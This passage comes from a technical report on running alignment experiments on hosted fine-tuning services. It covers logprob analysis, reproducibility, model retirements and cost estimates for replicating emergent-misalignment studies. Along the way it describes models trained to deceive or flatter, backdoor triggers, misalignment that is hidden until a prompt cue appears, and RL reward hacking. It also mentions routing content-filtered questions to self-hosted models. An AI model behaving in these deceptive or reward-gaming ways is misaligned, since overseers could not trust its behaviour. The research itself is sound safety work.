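The workaround fails when activations have to affect every update or every generated token. This rules out losses on activations, such as representation rerouting, and steering the model while it generates rollouts. A researcher also can't use a probe to stop a rollout partway through, because the sampler returns only text and logprobs.

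Those studies need a trainer whose code the researcher can change. Options for a group that wants to keep its Tinker-style script include SkyRL, an open-source RL library, and Together AI's xorl. *Emit loss_fn_outputs with logprobs for RL losses in forward_backward* (tyler-griggs, 2026) made SkyRL return the per-token logprobs that Tinker's published RL recipes need. Two of the recipes had crashed without them. Adding hooks to such a server is ordinary PyTorch work.

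### What logprobs alone can show

Logprobs can show a lot about what training changed. The simplest method is to score the same text with the base and trained models and subtract one set of logprobs from the other. Suppose a researcher has trained a model to flatter its users and scores an honest review of a bad poem. If most tokens barely change but "unfortunately" falls from −1 to −4, the trained model is about twenty times less likely to begin the criticism with that word. Repeating this over thousands of documents shows where the two models differ, without the researcher having to guess which prompts would reveal it.

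Logprobs are especially useful for measuring rare behaviours. An answer with a logprob of −14 has a probability of about 1 in 1.2 million. Sampling 1.2 million answers of 100 tokens to find it would cost about $72 on Qwen3-8B, while scoring it directly takes one pass over a few hundred tokens and costs far less than a cent. The direct score covers only that exact wording, so measuring the behaviour as a whole requires adding up the probabilities of several phrasings or scoring just the first word that commits the model to the behaviour. The researcher can use the same approach to test thousands of candidate triggers for a hidden backdoor.

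Tinker can return alternative tokens, which show what else the model might have written at each point in a transcript. Where a model admits to cheating, for example, they could show that a denial was almost as likely. Thinking Machines samples these tokens in the same pass that processes the prompt, so the researcher doesn't have to generate a new answer from every position.

But logprobs don't show why a model gives one answer a higher probability than another. A model that is lying and one that is mistaken can assign the same probability to the same false statement. Telling these cases apart is one of the main reasons to use a probe.

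Logprobs do contain the model's last activation, in principle. Just before choosing a token, the model multiplies its final vector z by a matrix with one row, uᵥ, for each token v in the vocabulary. Hence

log p(v) = uᵥ·z − c

where c is the same for every token. The researcher knows uᵥ from the public weights, plus the adapter if training changed that layer. In Qwen3-8B, z has 4,096 entries, so logprobs for 4,097 suitably chosen tokens would determine both z and c, apart from rounding error. Tinker lets the researcher name the tokens but limits the size of such requests, so it may take several. The result would support a probe on the final vector, but not on the middle layers, where researchers more often look for signs of deception.

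## Can another researcher reproduce the result?

Reproducing a result can mean repeating a training run exactly, running the same code months later, or reaching the same conclusion with different software and hardware. Hosted services are poorly suited to repeating a run exactly. Old code runs only while the provider offers the base model, and the main providers withdrew models quickly in 2026. Testing the conclusion on other software and hardware is more realistic, because most of the base models are public and open-source software now accepts the same training scripts.

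### Repeating a run exactly

An exact repeat needs the same starting weights, data, random choices and arithmetic. A Tinker user controls the data and its order, and can set a seed to fix the adapter's starting weights, which otherwise differ from run to run.

The user can't make the arithmetic repeat exactly, because rounding on a shared server depends partly on what other customers are doing. The sampled text can therefore differ between runs even if the sampler uses the same random numbers. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the random number is 0.50005, so the sampler picks the second token. If rounding raises the first token's probability to 0.5001, the same random number picks the first token instead.

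A shift of that size changes about one token choice in 10,000, so about 9.5% of 1,000-token answers would differ somewhere. In the GPT-OSS-120B example from the cost comparison, about 97 of the 1,024 rollouts in the first step would differ before the first update, and the two runs would have different weights from then on. SFT is easier to reproduce because the model learns from fixed examples and samples nothing. Two SFT runs with the same data and seed should have nearly identical loss curves.

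The hardware and software can also change. In its October 2026 review of Tinker's first year, Thinking Machines Lab said it had moved the service to newer GPUs twice, without giving dates, and had optimised the kernels for training and sampling. Its software updates never pause a run, so a long run can start on one version and finish on another.

Changes to a hosted service matter most when a study compares two conditions. If a group trains its baseline in March and its treatment in May, a new kernel in April affects only the treatment. Alternating runs of the two conditions over the same few days avoids this.

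A group can also check for server changes by scoring a fixed set of reference texts. It scores 100,000 tokens ten times with the unmodified base model to measure the normal spread of the logprobs, then scores them again at the start and end of every run. On Qwen3-8B, each pass costs about two cents at November 2026 rates. A result outside the normal spread shows that something on the server has changed, but doesn't identify the change.

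Researchers know more about the hardware they train on when it is reserved. Together AI names the GPU type for its training-loop models, such as the B200 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, and Fireworks AI includes the GPU type in its training shapes. Both companies still choose the kernels.

### Running the same code later on Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab retired 19 models from Tinker on 12 June 2026. Its *Models & Pricing* lists them: all six Llama models, eleven Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Only Qwen3-8B remained from the original Qwen3 generation. The company had added Kimi-K2-Thinking on 12 December 2025, so researchers had six months to use it.

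Kimi-K2.5 followed on 12 July, a month later than first announced. The company scheduled three more models for retirement on 23 October: Qwen3.6-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. In mid-November it still listed prices for all three, marked "Retiring October 23", so anyone who needs one would have to check whether it still works.

When Tinker retires a base model, users can no longer train it or sample from it. An adapter shared only through its Tinker address will therefore probably stop working at that point.

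Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Deprecations* says the company retires models to keep its line-up current, and that regular updates keep the service fast. It may retire a model when a newer one from the same family performs as well or better, or when few customers use the older one. The company aims to give notice by email and in its documentation, but promises no minimum notice period. It advises customers to avoid depending on any specific model and to test replacements well before the retirement date.

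That is good advice for a company building a product, which can switch to any model that does the job. A published finding is about a specific model, so its authors can't avoid the dependence. The company suggests a replacement for every retired model, but many of them differ greatly from the original:

| Retired model | Suggested replacement | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Different maker, about nine times the size |
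| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-9B, chain of thought off | Different maker |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Different maker, 3B active parameters instead of 70B |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Different maker, about a twentieth of the size |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Newer generation, slightly smaller |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Kimi-K2.6 | Newer version, chain of thought optional |

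The removals affected pretrained-only models most. Seven of the 19 removed models were pretrained-only, and the two that remain are both Qwen3.5 models. A study of how a trait changes with size might have used the pretrained-only Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The suggested replacement for all three is Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which would leave the study with only one size.

In November 2025, Thinking Machines Lab invited researchers to replicate Constitutional AI starting from a pretrained-only model. Constitutional AI trains a model on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles. A group that chose a Llama model for the replication had seven months to finish.

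Moving to the suggested replacement may help only briefly. The company recommended Qwen3.6-27B to users of Qwen3-32B in June, then scheduled Qwen3.6-27B for retirement 19 weeks later.

### Why a different model is not a replication

Models from different families have learned from different text and had different safety training before a researcher fine-tunes them. Suppose a study found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad medical advice made it deceptive in other conversations. If Qwen3.5-9B does not become deceptive after the same training, the researcher can't tell from this experiment whether the original result was a fluke or Qwen's earlier training made it more resistant.

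A failed replication is stronger evidence against an effect if it uses the original model than if it uses a model from another family. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader gives the original effect a 70% chance of being real. A real effect would reappear 95% of the time on the same model but only 60% of the time on another family, and a false one would appear by chance 5% of the time on either. The reader's confidence would fall to 11% after a failure on the same model, but only to 50% after a failure on another family. A success on either would raise it to 97 or 98%, and a success on another family would also show that the effect is more general.

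Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, so their losses per token are not comparable, and a 500-token limit cuts answers off at different places. A learning rate that suited one model may be too high for the other, so researchers who change the model have to tune the settings again, which gives them more ways to get the result they expect.

Retirement of a model can also interrupt a study. Reviewers often ask for another control or more seeds, sometimes six months after the original runs. If the service has retired the model by then, the group can only run the new control on a different model, where it can't serve as a control for the original result. A group should train extra seeds and likely controls before the retirement date, even if it doesn't analyse them yet.

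### Retirements at Fireworks AI and Together AI

Fireworks AI promises at least two weeks' notice before it removes a model from serverless inference, and longer for popular models, but its *Do you provide notice before removing model availability* does not mention training. The company gave similar notice for training in one recent case. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it announced on 18 October that a DeepSeek V4 Flash model would leave the serverless training pool on 2 November, and kept the model available on dedicated hardware.

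On 1 October 2026, Fireworks AI stopped accepting managed RL jobs, and customers could no longer fine-tune 70 models there at all, including GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2-Thinking and many older Qwen and Llama models. The company's changelog for the second half of September contains no advance notice, although customers may have received one by email. Fireworks AI said at the time that managed SFT and DPO were unaffected, but it had closed those too by late November. A researcher who had published a managed-job configuration would then have to rewrite it as a training loop.

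Together AI's *Deprecations* specifies two or three weeks' notice for most inference models but specifies no notice period for fine-tuning. On 29 July 2026 the company removed more than a hundred entries from its fine-tuning catalogue, some of which were the same model with different context lengths. It removed almost all of its Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-8B. For several pretrained-only models it suggests a chat-tuned replacement, which would be unsuitable for most experiments that need a pretrained-only model.

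Together AI opened its training-loop service on 13 October and retired MiniMax M3 from it three weeks later. But existing reservations keep running and customers can still download their checkpoints, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026). According to its *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ*, support staff can rarely restore a model for one customer after it has been removed from serverless inference.

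| Service | Notice promised | Removals from training in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Advance notice, no fixed period | 19 models on 12 June, one on 12 July |
| Fireworks AI | Two weeks or more, for serverless inference | 70 models on 1 October, one from the serverless pool on 2 November |
| Together AI | Two or three weeks for most inference models | More than 100 entries on 29 July, three on 11 September, one by 3 November |

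Together AI also redirects inference requests for some models to newer versions, with three days' notice, when it considers the new release an upgrade of the same model. Requests for DeepSeek-V3, for example, go to DeepSeek-V3.1. Changes such as safety tuning can count as an upgrade. If a researcher uses a hosted model as the judge in an RL reward, the reward can therefore change halfway through a project even though the script stays the same. Running the judge on a dedicated endpoint avoids the redirect.

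A group that wants others to be able to reproduce its work can choose a model that several providers offer. In October and November 2026, all three main providers could train Qwen3.8-27B.

### Versions and defaults

The researcher can pin the version of the provider's client software, though this controls only the software on the researcher's machine. Thinking Machines Lab publishes its *Tinker Python SDK* in numbered releases, so a script can require version 0.25.0, for instance, and install the same files a year later.

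Tinker doesn't give the model itself a version number. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a researcher starting a LoRA run can set the model's name, the rank, the seed, the types of layer to adapt, and notes of their own, but not the model's revision. Every model on Hugging Face has a revision history, and developers sometimes correct the tokenizer or chat template after release. A Tinker user can record which revision of the tokenizer the script loaded, but can't choose which revision of the weights the server uses.

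A service can change its defaults even if the researcher keeps the same client version. On 29 September 2026, Together AI raised the maximum LoRA rank in managed jobs from 64 to 128 for most models. From version 2.36.0, its client uses a separate default rank, which is 64 for these models, while earlier versions use the maximum. A script that doesn't set the rank and runs on an older client would therefore have trained a rank-64 adapter in August and a rank-128 adapter, with twice as many parameters, in October. The default in the company's web console rose from 8 to 64. If a paper reports only "the default rank", the rank could be 8, 64 or 128.

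The same update reduced the batch size of LoRA jobs on three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters from 16 to 2. One pass over 4,100 examples used to take 257 updates and now takes 2,050, so a published learning rate may no longer suit the job. Training-loop APIs are safer in this respect because the researcher's script sets the batch size.

In October 2026 Fireworks AI changed how its client and its published RL script handle failed turns in agent tasks. When the software can't parse a turn, the script now discards the whole episode, including earlier turns that worked. Two groups that run the same recipe with different versions of the software may therefore train on different episodes. The script counts the discarded episodes, and a paper should report this count because it shows how selective the training data was.

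A configuration file published with a paper might list settings that had no effect on the run. For example, the open-source training tool retrain has settings for the sampling software, the attention kernel and the GPUs, but ignores all of them when training runs on Tinker.

| Item | Can a Tinker user fix it? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Client version | Yes | Exact version number |
| Data and order | Yes | The data file, after tokenization |
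| Starting adapter | Yes, with a seed | The seed and an export of the starting adapter |
| Optimiser settings | Yes | Every value, including defaults |
| Revision of the base model | No | The model's name, the date and reference logprobs |
| GPUs, kernels and server version | No | Dates and reference logprobs |
| Sampled text | No | Every rollout |

Tinker offers some help with record-keeping. Researchers can attach notes to a run, such as the exact code version, and can query the server for its current models and limits. Thinking Machines also publishes its model list as a machine-readable file. A script can save this file at the start of each run to record which models were available, and can warn the group when its model disappears from the list.

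### Public weights and fragile local set-ups

When a provider retires a public model, researchers lose a cheap way to train it, but the weights stay on Hugging Face. Anyone can still train Llama-3.1-8B on one rented GPU. Tinker, Fireworks AI and Together AI's fine-tuning service had all dropped Kimi-K2-Thinking by 1 October 2026, and it is harder to train without them because just running a model of its size takes at least eight H100s. Retirement therefore does the most harm to studies of very large models, where hosted training also saves the most money.

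With the published adapter and the base model, another group can rerun every evaluation, try new prompts and look for the trait in the activations without repeating the training. These checks test the claims about the trained model, but not whether the same training would produce the trait again.

Owning the GPUs doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) blame much of the trouble in alignment research on "ad-hoc glue code", the scripts that connect one training library to another. They give the example of TRL, Hugging Face's standard library for SFT and RL, and Unsloth, a faster alternative that, when imported, replaces parts of the underlying Transformers library. If both are in the same environment, Unsloth's replacements can affect a run meant to use only TRL. Two people with identical settings can then get different training behaviour because their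 scripts import the libraries in a different order.

The paper proposes a toolkit, AlignTune, as the solution. AlignTune blocks Unsloth's changes when the user selects TRL, loads Unsloth only on request, and gives both libraries the same settings. It also keeps reward functions in one registry, so a reader can see which reward a run used. Lyngkhoi and colleagues are promoting their own toolkit, but the conflict they describe between the libraries is specific and easy to check.

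A hosted service avoids this conflict because the training libraries run on the provider's machines. But a group that trains locally can find the cause of such a problem, fix it, and publish the exact environment. Old versions of open-source software also stay available. SkyRL, an RL library from Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and the company Anyscale, has changed a lot since its first release in May 2025, but its developers still name the exact version of the code that reproduces their original results. Users of Tinker, by contrast, can't go back to the server software that Tinker ran in May 2026.

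### Running Tinker scripts on other hardware

A researcher can now run a Tinker script on their own server. Thinking Machines encouraged this in November 2025 by listing a self-hosted version of its API among the community projects it wanted to see. SkyRL's developers had released a first version the month before. Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) announced in February that any script written for Tinker could run on the user's own GPUs through SkyRL without code changes.

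SkyRL supports the calls that make up a training loop: `forward_backward`, `optim_step`, `sample`, and functions for saving and loading checkpoints. Moritz and Griggs (2026) added custom losses, training across several machines, and support for Llama 3 in a January 2026 release. The Llama 3 support became more useful in June, when Tinker dropped its Llama models.

*Tutorial*, a guide on Google's developer forum, describes the server as having three layers. The first accepts requests over the network, stores them in a database and returns an identifier that the script can use to collect the result. The second combines waiting requests into batches. The third turns the batches into training and sampling operations on GPUs or on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Moritz and Griggs published instructions for Qwen3-4B on eight H100s when they first released a version that could run RL from start to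 finish. By September 2026 the project also had a guide to RL on a model with 397 billion parameters.

Griggs and colleagues give no comparison between results from SkyRL and results from the hosted service. Their claim is only that the same script runs, and even that needed a fix to the logprobs SkyRL returned. Several differences could change a result without causing an error:

- The same seed can produce different starting weights in different software.
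- The scaling constant α may differ from the one in Tinker's exported configuration file.
- Other software may not share adapter matrices among an MoE model's experts, as Tinker does.
- One program may sum a loss over tokens where another averages it.

A researcher can run a small, inexpensive test by training Qwen3-8B on the 1.64-million-token supervised dataset with three seeds on Tinker, for $2.16, and three on SkyRL. If results differ no more between the services than between seeds, in both held-out loss and the behaviour under study, SkyRL is a reasonable substitute for Tinker in that experiment. Three seeds can only reveal a large difference. An RL experiment needs a separate test that runs as long as the original, to catch numerical problems that appear late in training.

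Twinkle and Together AI offer alternatives to SkyRL. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* modifies the `tinker` package so that existing code sends its requests to a Twinkle server, which can run on the user's own machine. Together AI's xorl server lets the user set α as well as the rank, which makes it easier to match an adapter from Tinker. For people who would rather not run a server, Together AI's hosted training-loop service accepts Tinker scripts once the user changes the import line and, if necessary, the base model.

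### What a paper should publish

Thinking Machines advises researchers to try several settings, especially learning rates, and to publish raw rollouts along with their reasons for departing from earlier work. A paper based on hosted training needs some further details, because readers can't inspect the server:

- **Model:** the full name of the base model, the Hugging Face revision of the tokenizer, the chat template, and whether the chain of thought was on.
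- **Service:** the provider, the type of service, the start and end date of every run, the GPU type if the provider states it, and any announced retirement date.
- **Code:** the training script, and the exact version of every package it uses, including the provider's client and recipes.
- **Settings:** every value the run used, including defaults. For LoRA this means the rank, α, the seed and the types of layer adapted. For RL it also includes the clipping limits and the maximum age of rollouts.
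- **Data:** the training examples in the order the model saw them, as token numbers with their loss weights.
- **Rewards:** the reward code, and the name, version, prompt and dates of use of any judge model.
- **Rollouts:** every rollout with its reward and the sampler's logprobs, including those the script discarded. At eight bytes per token, the 102.4 million tokens generated in the GPT-OSS-120B example take up about 0.8 gigabytes.
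- **Weights:** the starting adapter, the final one and several in between, on Hugging Face or another public archive as well as on Tinker. If the model is too dangerous to publish, the paper should explain how other researchers can request it.
- **Reference logprobs:** the base and trained models' logprobs for a few hundred fixed passages, so that readers can check that they have loaded the right weights.
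- **Diagnostics:** the loss, the reward and the gap between trainer and sampler at every step.
- **All runs:** the result for each seed, and a list of failed or abandoned runs with the reasons.
- **A second test:** where the budget allows, one repeat of the main comparison on another service or a self-hosted server, with the same base model.

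## Which published alignment experiments would fit on these services?

Most of the training in recent studies of emergent misalignment would run on a hosted service for one to ten dollars per run. But few of the studies would transfer without changes. The services have dropped some of the models and lack some of the adapter settings, and one study merges an adapter into the base model between two stages of training. Testing the trained models can cost more than training them.

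The cost estimates below use Tinker's November 2026 rates. Except where stated, they assume 400 tokens per training example and 300 per answer. For models without a current price, they use the Qwen3.8-27B rate, so they are only rough.

### A forecasting study trained on Tinker

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone can predict from a dataset alone that training on it will make a model misbehave. They fine-tuned twelve open-weight models on Tinker and five closed models through OpenAI's service. Most datasets had 1,000 examples. Some had a narrow flaw, such as business advice that always flatters the user. Others were harmless controls, or ordinary chat data with flawed examples mixed in. The Tinker runs used three epochs, a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 32, and rank-16 adapters (rank 64 for DeepSeek-V3.1).

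The team then tested the models for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind and 20 answers to each question. They counted a kind of misbehaviour as having emerged if it rose significantly and by more than the shift that harmless training usually causes in that model.

In the best forecasting method, an AI agent read the dataset and rated how strongly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined that rating with how often each kind of misbehaviour had emerged in other runs and how often the model showed it before training. Given one case where misbehaviour emerged and one where it didn't, this method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading AI models did so 48 to 65% of the time when they made the forecast directly. Fine-tuning Inkling as a forecaster raised its figure from 55 to 68%. The multiple-choice questions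 are only a proxy for real behaviour, and when the team used the forecasts to filter training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

Chen and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the largest cost of building the benchmark. They trained 154 of 240 possible model-dataset pairs for fitting the forecaster and 27 of 45 for the final test. At Tinker's rates, three passes over 1,000 examples cost $0.53 on Qwen3-8B and $4.92 on Qwen3.8-27B. At $4.92 each, the 181 pairs they trained would have cost about $890.

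The evaluation requires 64,000 answers from each trained model. If each question has 150 tokens, processing the prompts costs $1.87 on Qwen3-8B without a cache discount, over three times the cost of training. A researcher can cut this to about nine cents by sending each question once and reading the logprobs of the four answer letters, provided the model begins its answer with the letter.

Providers' content filters also blocked some questions about dangerous requests, so 110 of the 154 pairs lacked a score for at least one kind of misbehaviour. At most 80 of those pairs could have involved OpenAI models, so the gaps affected open-weight models too. A researcher can download the adapter and ask the blocked questions on a rented GPU.

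The study would already be hard to repeat on Tinker. Eight of the study's twelve open-weight models were no longer on the service or had reached their scheduled retirement date by 23 October 2026, in the month after the paper appeared.

Thinking Machines Lab has suggested other alignment projects for Tinker. One is a replication of Open Character Training, a published method for shaping an assistant's character. Another, a replication of Constitutional AI, would help separate the effect of the written principles from the effect of the model that interprets them.

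### Large models and early stopping

Alignment papers that used these services are hard to count because papers don't always name the company that trained their models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained adapters on models with up to 671 billion parameters, but they don't name a training service in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned twelve open-weight models on 5,400 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and separately on secure code, with two random seeds, which implies 48 runs. A model counted as showing emergent misalignment if the version trained on insecure code completed 240 unfinished sentences, on subjects such as power and deception, in a significantly more harmful way than the version trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion with both seeds. Three others met it with one seed, so a study with a single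 seed could easily have classified them differently.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during each run of about 40 steps. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, they found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task but was not yet misaligned. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 and was still aligned. They couldn't repeat this analysis on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service returned only the final model. Instead, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which reduced the gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale. On a training-loop API, the researcher's script can save a checkpoint after any step. Saving eight checkpoints from each of 48 runs would produce 384, almost four times Tinker's free allowance.

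Hosted training suits this design because the largest models need so much hardware. One run has about 2.16 million training tokens, which would cost $1.59 on GPT-OSS-120B and $69 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Even DeepSeek-V3.1, which has about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi-K3.1-Pro, would need 17 H100s just to hold its weights at two bytes per parameter. Renting three eight-GPU machines for this would cost about $66 an hour.

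But Tinker retired Qwen3-235B in June 2026 and scheduled DeepSeek-V3.1 for retirement in October, and these were the only two models that showed a consistent effect. Of the twelve models, it still offers GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which didn't become misaligned after training on insecure code with either seed. Repeating the experiment on those two would probably find no misalignment, but that wouldn't contradict the original result.

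A dataset of bad medical advice is more promising for the remaining models, because it made all twelve models misaligned on the same test. That result is less surprising because several of the test's questions also concern people's safety. Early stopping didn't prevent the misalignment, which appeared before any model had learned 90% of the task.

### Eight models and thirteen datasets

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which makes 104 runs. Twelve of the datasets have matched controls with the same prompts but good answers. Training every model on those controls would add 96 runs, for a total of 200.

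Their benchmark measures eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items from outside the subject of the training data. For each behaviour it reports

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before training and r′ the rate afterwards. If the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, Δ is 0.25, a quarter of the largest possible increase. The average over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and susceptibility showed no clear relation to size. Schreiber and Goldstein did find such a relation, but it depended on models with more than 200 billion parameters.

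The benchmark also detected effects that did not show up on the eight questions most studies use. Models trained on insecure code had an average score of zero on those questions across the eight models, but their Δ for discrimination was 0.18.

Most of the training recipe would transfer to Tinker. The loss covers only the assistant's answers, which the researcher can reproduce with token weights. The script can also set the learning-rate schedule, the gradient limit and the seed for the starting adapter. The study uses about 16,000 tokens per batch, so a dataset of 6,000 examples takes about 146 steps.

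The adapter's scale is harder to match. The study uses rank 32 and an α of 64, but divides α by the square root of the rank, so it multiplies BA by 11.3. If Tinker uses an α of 32 at this rank, as in its published rank-16 example, it multiplies BA by 1. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00011 would roughly compensate at first, because the size of AdamW's updates depends mainly on the learning rate and B would grow about 11 times as fast. But A would also change about 11 times as fast as in the study. A researcher should therefore try several learning rates and compare the loss curves.

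In November 2026 Tinker offered Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B but had retired Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. A researcher would have to check each provider's catalogue for the three Gemma models and Ministral-3-14B. Together AI's managed jobs also accept outside models from Hugging Face.

The next table shows the estimated cost for the two models on Tinker. The estimates assume 6,000 examples per dataset, 25 training runs per model, and ten answers to each test item from each of the 25 trained models and the original.

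| Model | Training, 25 runs | Generating answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $26 | $150 | $176 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $246 | $1,397 | $1,643 |

Generating the answers costs almost six times as much as training. Scoring them costs extra, because two judge models each score every answer for behaviour and coherence. One judge is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which needs at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs or a paid hosting service. If all 200 training runs cost as much as those on Qwen3.8-27B, training would cost about $2,000.

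Domingues and colleagues used a single seed because additional seeds would have required much more computing. Their confidence intervals therefore account for the choice of test items but not for variation between training runs. Repeating all 25 Qwen3-8B runs with a second seed would cost $26 for training and $144 for generating answers, excluding scoring.

A hosted run might also help explain why Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 use a newer kind, which the study's adapters didn't train, and this may have limited their effect. Tinker's published example adapter for Qwen3.5-4B includes matrices from a newer kind of attention, so a Tinker run on Qwen3.8-27B might train those layers' attention too. The researcher can check by listing the matrices in the exported adapter. If the model became misaligned after this more complete training,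 the limited adapters would be a likely reason why it hardly changed in the study.

### Small datasets and distillation

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where misalignment spreads. They built twelve datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each dataset has 4,100 training prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. They used single GPUs to train adapters for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

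Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical text. Training on good answers from almost any of the twelve datasets reversed the misalignment.

At 400 tokens per example, each dataset is the same size as the one in the $0.72 supervised run in the cost comparison above. Training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on the bad answers in each of the twelve datasets would cost $8.66. Retraining each of those twelve models on the good answers in each dataset would take another 144 runs and cost $104.

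In November 2026, Tinker did not offer any of the study's main models, which were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Renting a GPU would be a practical way to keep the original models. An H100 running at a fifth of its maximum speed would finish one Qwen2.5-14B run in about eight minutes, and all twelve in just over an hour and a half, for a total of about $4.

The study's second half concerns subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from harmless-looking training data. Askin and colleagues compared SFT on a misaligned teacher's answers, off-policy distillation on the teacher's full probabilities for those answers, and on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scored the tokens the student chose. Misalignment still passed to the student under on-policy distillation, about as strongly as under off-policy distillation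 and more strongly than under SFT.

Tinker can run SFT and on-policy distillation. For a Qwen3-8B student with 4,100 prompts, on-policy distillation would cost about $1.86, including the teacher's scoring. Off-policy distillation would have to use the teacher's 20 most likely tokens instead of the full vocabulary. A hosted study could therefore test the new finding about on-policy distillation directly, but could only approximate the comparison with full-vocabulary off-policy distillation.

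For the study's experiments on artificial data, the team also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch. Hosted services start from existing models, so researchers would need their own GPU for this part, though a gaming card would be enough for a model of that size.

### Training in two stages

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training a model to recognise its own writing can reverse or prevent emergent misalignment. They showed a model two summaries of an article, one written by the model and one by Claude, and trained it to pick its own. They compared this with training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice and general-knowledge questions.

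The team trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct with rank-32 adapters in the open-source program Axolotl. They ran each condition with five seeds. On GPT-4.1, all four kinds of training reversed most of the misalignment, lowering the average score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model. When the team applied the training first, to prevent misalignment, only self-recognition training improved all four measures of misalignment.

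For the two open-weight models, the main experiments imply 310 runs:

| Experiment | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 30 runs that cause misalignment | 120 runs that try to reverse it |
| Prevention | 40 runs of preventive training | 120 runs that try to cause misalignment |

Training would cost about $2,260 at the Qwen3.8-27B rate if the 150 runs that cause misalignment have 6,000 examples each and the other 160 have 2,000 examples of 600 tokens. The script would also have to sample new summaries from the model before each round of self-recognition training, which a hosted sampler can do.

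The main obstacle is that Tagade and colleagues merged the first adapter into the base model before the second stage. Tinker has no documented way to load the merged model, and continuing to train the same adapter instead would change the experiment. Together AI's managed jobs could accept the merged models through Hugging Face, but the researcher would have to upload 70 of them at 64 to 72 gigabytes each, or nearly five terabytes in total.

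Neither Tinker nor Together AI listed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for training in late 2026, so a researcher using either service would need a replacement model. All three main providers offer Qwen3.8-27B, but it hardly became misaligned in the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, which would leave almost nothing to reverse or prevent. Researchers should first run a short trial to check that the replacement becomes misaligned.

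The GPT-4.1 part can't move to an open-weight service. One dataset with randomly assigned self-recognition labels also triggered OpenAI's safeguards.

Two-stage experiments also need to be tested with prompts that resemble the first stage's training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples. The models could appear aligned on the usual questions but misbehave when the prompt resembled the original coding task. Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect. A GPT-4.1 model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 2.1% in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code.

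Dubiński and colleagues also found the mixing effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, so it isn't limited to closed models. Training Qwen3-8B on five mixtures with three seeds each, at 6,000 examples per run, would cost about $16. Insecure code seldom affected small models in the studies above, so medical advice would be a better choice of harmful data. The test prompts would then need medical cues instead of coding ones.

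The training method can change the result too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but full-parameter training on the same data did not. LoRA also moved the model's activations towards a direction associated with misalignment, while full-parameter training moved them away from it. Other studies have produced emergent misalignment with full-parameter training, so this may be an exception. Even so, a LoRA-only service could show an effect that full-parameter training wouldn't. Tinker could run only the LoRA part of this comparison, so a researcher would need Fireworks AI, Together AI or rented GPUs for the full-parameter part.

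### A model trained to exploit its reward

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used RL to deliberately train models that exploit loopholes in maths and coding tasks. The researchers first trained models without a loophole. They then trained others with one, such as a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer or a flaw in the reward model, and continued until the second model earned a higher reward than the first. To identify cheating answers, they removed the loophole or changed the hint. A Qwen2.5-3B model that had learned to copy the hint failed when the hint was wrong or missing.

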